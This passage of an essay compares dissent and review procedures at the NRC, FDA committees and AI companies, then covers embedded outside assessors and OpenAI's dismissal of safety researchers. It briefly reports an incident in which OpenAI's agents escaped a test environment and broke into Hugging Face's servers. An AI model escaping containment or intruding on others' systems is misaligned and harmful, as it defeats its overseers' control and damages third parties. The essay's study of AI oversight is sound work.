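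The surveys give some support to the second explanation. The NRC was encouraged that only 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* says that only 15% were willing, but it probably reverses the figure, since the NRC was describing its own survey. Even so, 15% is a lot if it includes the people with the most awkward things to report, because the procedure cannot bring out a warning known to one member if that member is unwilling to use it.

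The same group reports that 53% of staff thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The two figures can both be right because they come from different questions about different procedures. Some staff may have been more honest about fear when describing their colleagues than when describing themselves. Or they may have overestimated everyone else's fear, which would itself discourage them from objecting, as in pluralistic ignorance. The group also says that the share of staff who felt unable to report a suspected legal violation for fear of reprisal rose every year from 2010 to 2015, reaching 13%.

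A 2000 audit of an earlier version of the differing professional opinion programme found that staff strongly believed filing would harm their careers and saw many management actions as retaliation, according to the NRC. Renee Pedersen, who had run both procedures for years, examined the issue again in a 2018 study. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, describes the study as a 100-page report that the NRC circulated internally in the month Pedersen retired. It included surveys of people who had used the programme, and all the 2016 respondents felt that they had lost work activities and promotions because of it, Utility Dive reported.

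With so few filings a year, "all the responses" may have come from a handful of people, and those who felt wronged had more reason to reply. They may also have been wrong about why somebody else got the promotion. But people deciding whether to file act on what they believe will happen, and they can ask a colleague who has filed. NRC says it later revised its directive on differing professional opinions partly in response to Pedersen's study. I would want to see a later survey before concluding that the revision helped.

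The programme's other weakness is delay. The 2000 audit found that only one of seven offices met the suggested milestones for the less formal route, and that formal opinions could take years to resolve. An objection to a part that is about to fly needs an answer before the flight. In October 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) was still recommending faster handling, along with responses in proportion to safety significance and "off-ramps" that settle a dispute without escalating it. Off-ramps would save time, but they could return the objection to the people who had already rejected it. That seems acceptable for a dispute over the wording of a guide, but much less so for one over a failed part.

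### Voting at the same time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs. Members used to vote in turn. The FDA switched to simultaneous voting because of concern about herding, in which people copy earlier votes instead of using their own judgment.

Herding can happen even when everybody reasons well. Suppose a drug is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each of ten experts privately reaches the right view 70% of the time. The first two vote that it is safe. The third privately thinks it is unsafe, but the first two votes are evidence as well. The odds that the drug is safe are

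(0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3

or 70%, so the third expert votes "safe" too. This vote tells the fourth expert nothing, because the third would have cast it either way. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. If the drug is in fact unsafe, the first two will both be mistaken 9% of the time, and the committee will then approve it unanimously. When ten such experts vote at once without conferring, the chance of a unanimous mistake is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

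If a doubt survives the discussion, simultaneous voting preserves it until the count, when somebody can ask about it. But an expert who gave up the doubt an hour before the vote, after a senior colleague dismissed it, will still vote "safe".

The economists Newham and Midjord studied FDA committees for signs of herding. An expert who votes like the previous speaker may have copied the vote or may have found the same presentation convincing. The change in voting procedure helps separate these explanations, because members discussed the evidence both before and after the change but could see earlier votes only before it. If agreement fell after the change, herding would be a likely cause, unless the drugs under review had also become more controversial. Less copying would not prove that the committees gave better advice. To judge the advice, researchers would need to know which drugs were harmful,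 and trials and sales provide much better evidence about approved drugs than rejected ones.

Simultaneous voting is worth having on a launch board because it takes almost no effort, but it is unlikely to help much because the inspector's "no" would still be one vote in four.

### Release boards at AI companies

OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that it had consolidated "all governance" of safety under its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose chair had worked at the company for five years. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations about risks and safeguards to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. Insiders know the models well and can get answers quickly, but they have the same employer, work toward the same release date, and lack a separate chain of authority like the one NASA gives its safety engineers.

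A recommendation that "safeguards are sufficient" could come from a unanimous committee or a divided one, and leaders who see only the recommendation can't tell which. They are in the position of the shuttle managers who heard only that the contractor recommended launching. Requiring dissenters to attach a written objection with their reasons would fix this and add only a page or two. It would also have made OpenAI's testers say what "felt" off about GPT-4o in 2025, which might have been the more useful effect.

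### Outside assessors with inside access

Companies have also begun to bring in outside assessors, who have no promotion to lose and, if they have the right to publish, can make a warning public without going through the release board.

In 2025 OpenAI's external testers had no such right. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that testers signed non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviewed and approved what they published, for confidentiality and accuracy. A sample contract required written approval before any publication. A company with that power can block an unwelcome finding, even if it never does.

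In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised something similar. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication during negotiations because they feared for their trade secrets. Another person pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

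Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions in their reports but cannot veto them.

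OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication. The table gives the main terms for three of the teams.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected records |
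| What the company can keep out of the public report | Non-public information | Confidential information, and some of what employees say | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can say about it | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected its conclusions | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

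Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he was glad the pilot was happening and thought OpenAI had picked good assessors.

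One of Apollo's terms affects warnings known to one person. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Such a rule is sensible because an employee may be misinformed or passing on gossip. But suppose the inspector tells a visiting assessor about the bolt test, and the only copy of the report is in a system the assessor cannot open. If the company refused to attest, the public would learn that it had declined to confirm something, but not that a bolt had failed.

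Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can stop a release and may see more than the public does. Transluce can also take disputes over access to the committee. Reporting to the committee may matter more for a lone warning than publication does. The arrangement resembles NASA's rule that notice must reach at least two levels up, except that the assessor has no career inside the company to protect.

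The first results from Anthropic show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR put this disagreement with the company's safety assessment on the public record under its own name, which an internal committee member would seldom manage to do.

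In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore get METR's conclusions, some of its reasons and a description of what was withheld. As with the reviewers who reported only probabilities, that may be enough if readers trust METR's judgment, but it gives them little to combine with facts of their own.

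There is at least one sign that companies make changes in response to reviews. After an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to update the public version along lines METR had already seen and reviewed. A postponed release or an extra safeguard would be stronger evidence than a revised document.

Money complicates this, because an assessor that hopes for another contract, or just another invitation, has something to lose. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

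### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

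OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no details.

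*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives accounts from all three. Korbak said he was told orally, not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang was told the reason was access to an executive's email, but said the company had granted that access for recruiting and the IT department had never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

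Without the details, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and all three people have an obvious interest in an explanation that reflects better on them. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, an employee who wants to tell METR about a worrying test result knows that a colleague whose job was talking to METR says he lost it for how he did so. The employee doesn't know what was allowed, so the safest course is to say less. OpenAI could make this less likely by publishing examples of what employees may tell an assessor, without discussing the three cases.

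The only evidence we have that people are afraid is the letter, and the people who wrote it are not neutral. An anonymous staff survey like the NRC's would be much better evidence. The letter writers also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, although the access it granted in the pilot was narrower than Altman had promised.

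### Finding a fact that nobody has flagged

None of the dissent procedures would have helped with the sealant, because the structures engineer doesn't disagree with launching. The engineer has nothing to elevate and no reason to refuse a signature, and would vote to launch whether or not the votes were simultaneous. NASA's advice that managers should seek out dissent wouldn't help either, for the same reason.

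Someone has to review the facts without waiting for an objection. A technical authority could do this by examining the part records itself, but only if one person saw the batch number, the storage temperature and the supplier's change of sealant together. Columbia's engineers were trying to do something similar when they asked for photographs of the wing. They were asking for permission to collect evidence, which a right to be heard does not necessarily include.

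This may be where outside assessors are most useful. For its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the monitoring logs, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. This search doesn't depend on an employee having noticed a problem first. OpenAI sets the limits of the search, and METR chooses its priorities within them.

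Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of access is essential, because outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo stood to gain from this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote the paper, but I think the argument is right. An assessor who arrives on Thursday to inspect a finished capsule can't see that a bolt came from batch 12 or that the batch spent the winter in the cold, because that information is in someone else's records.
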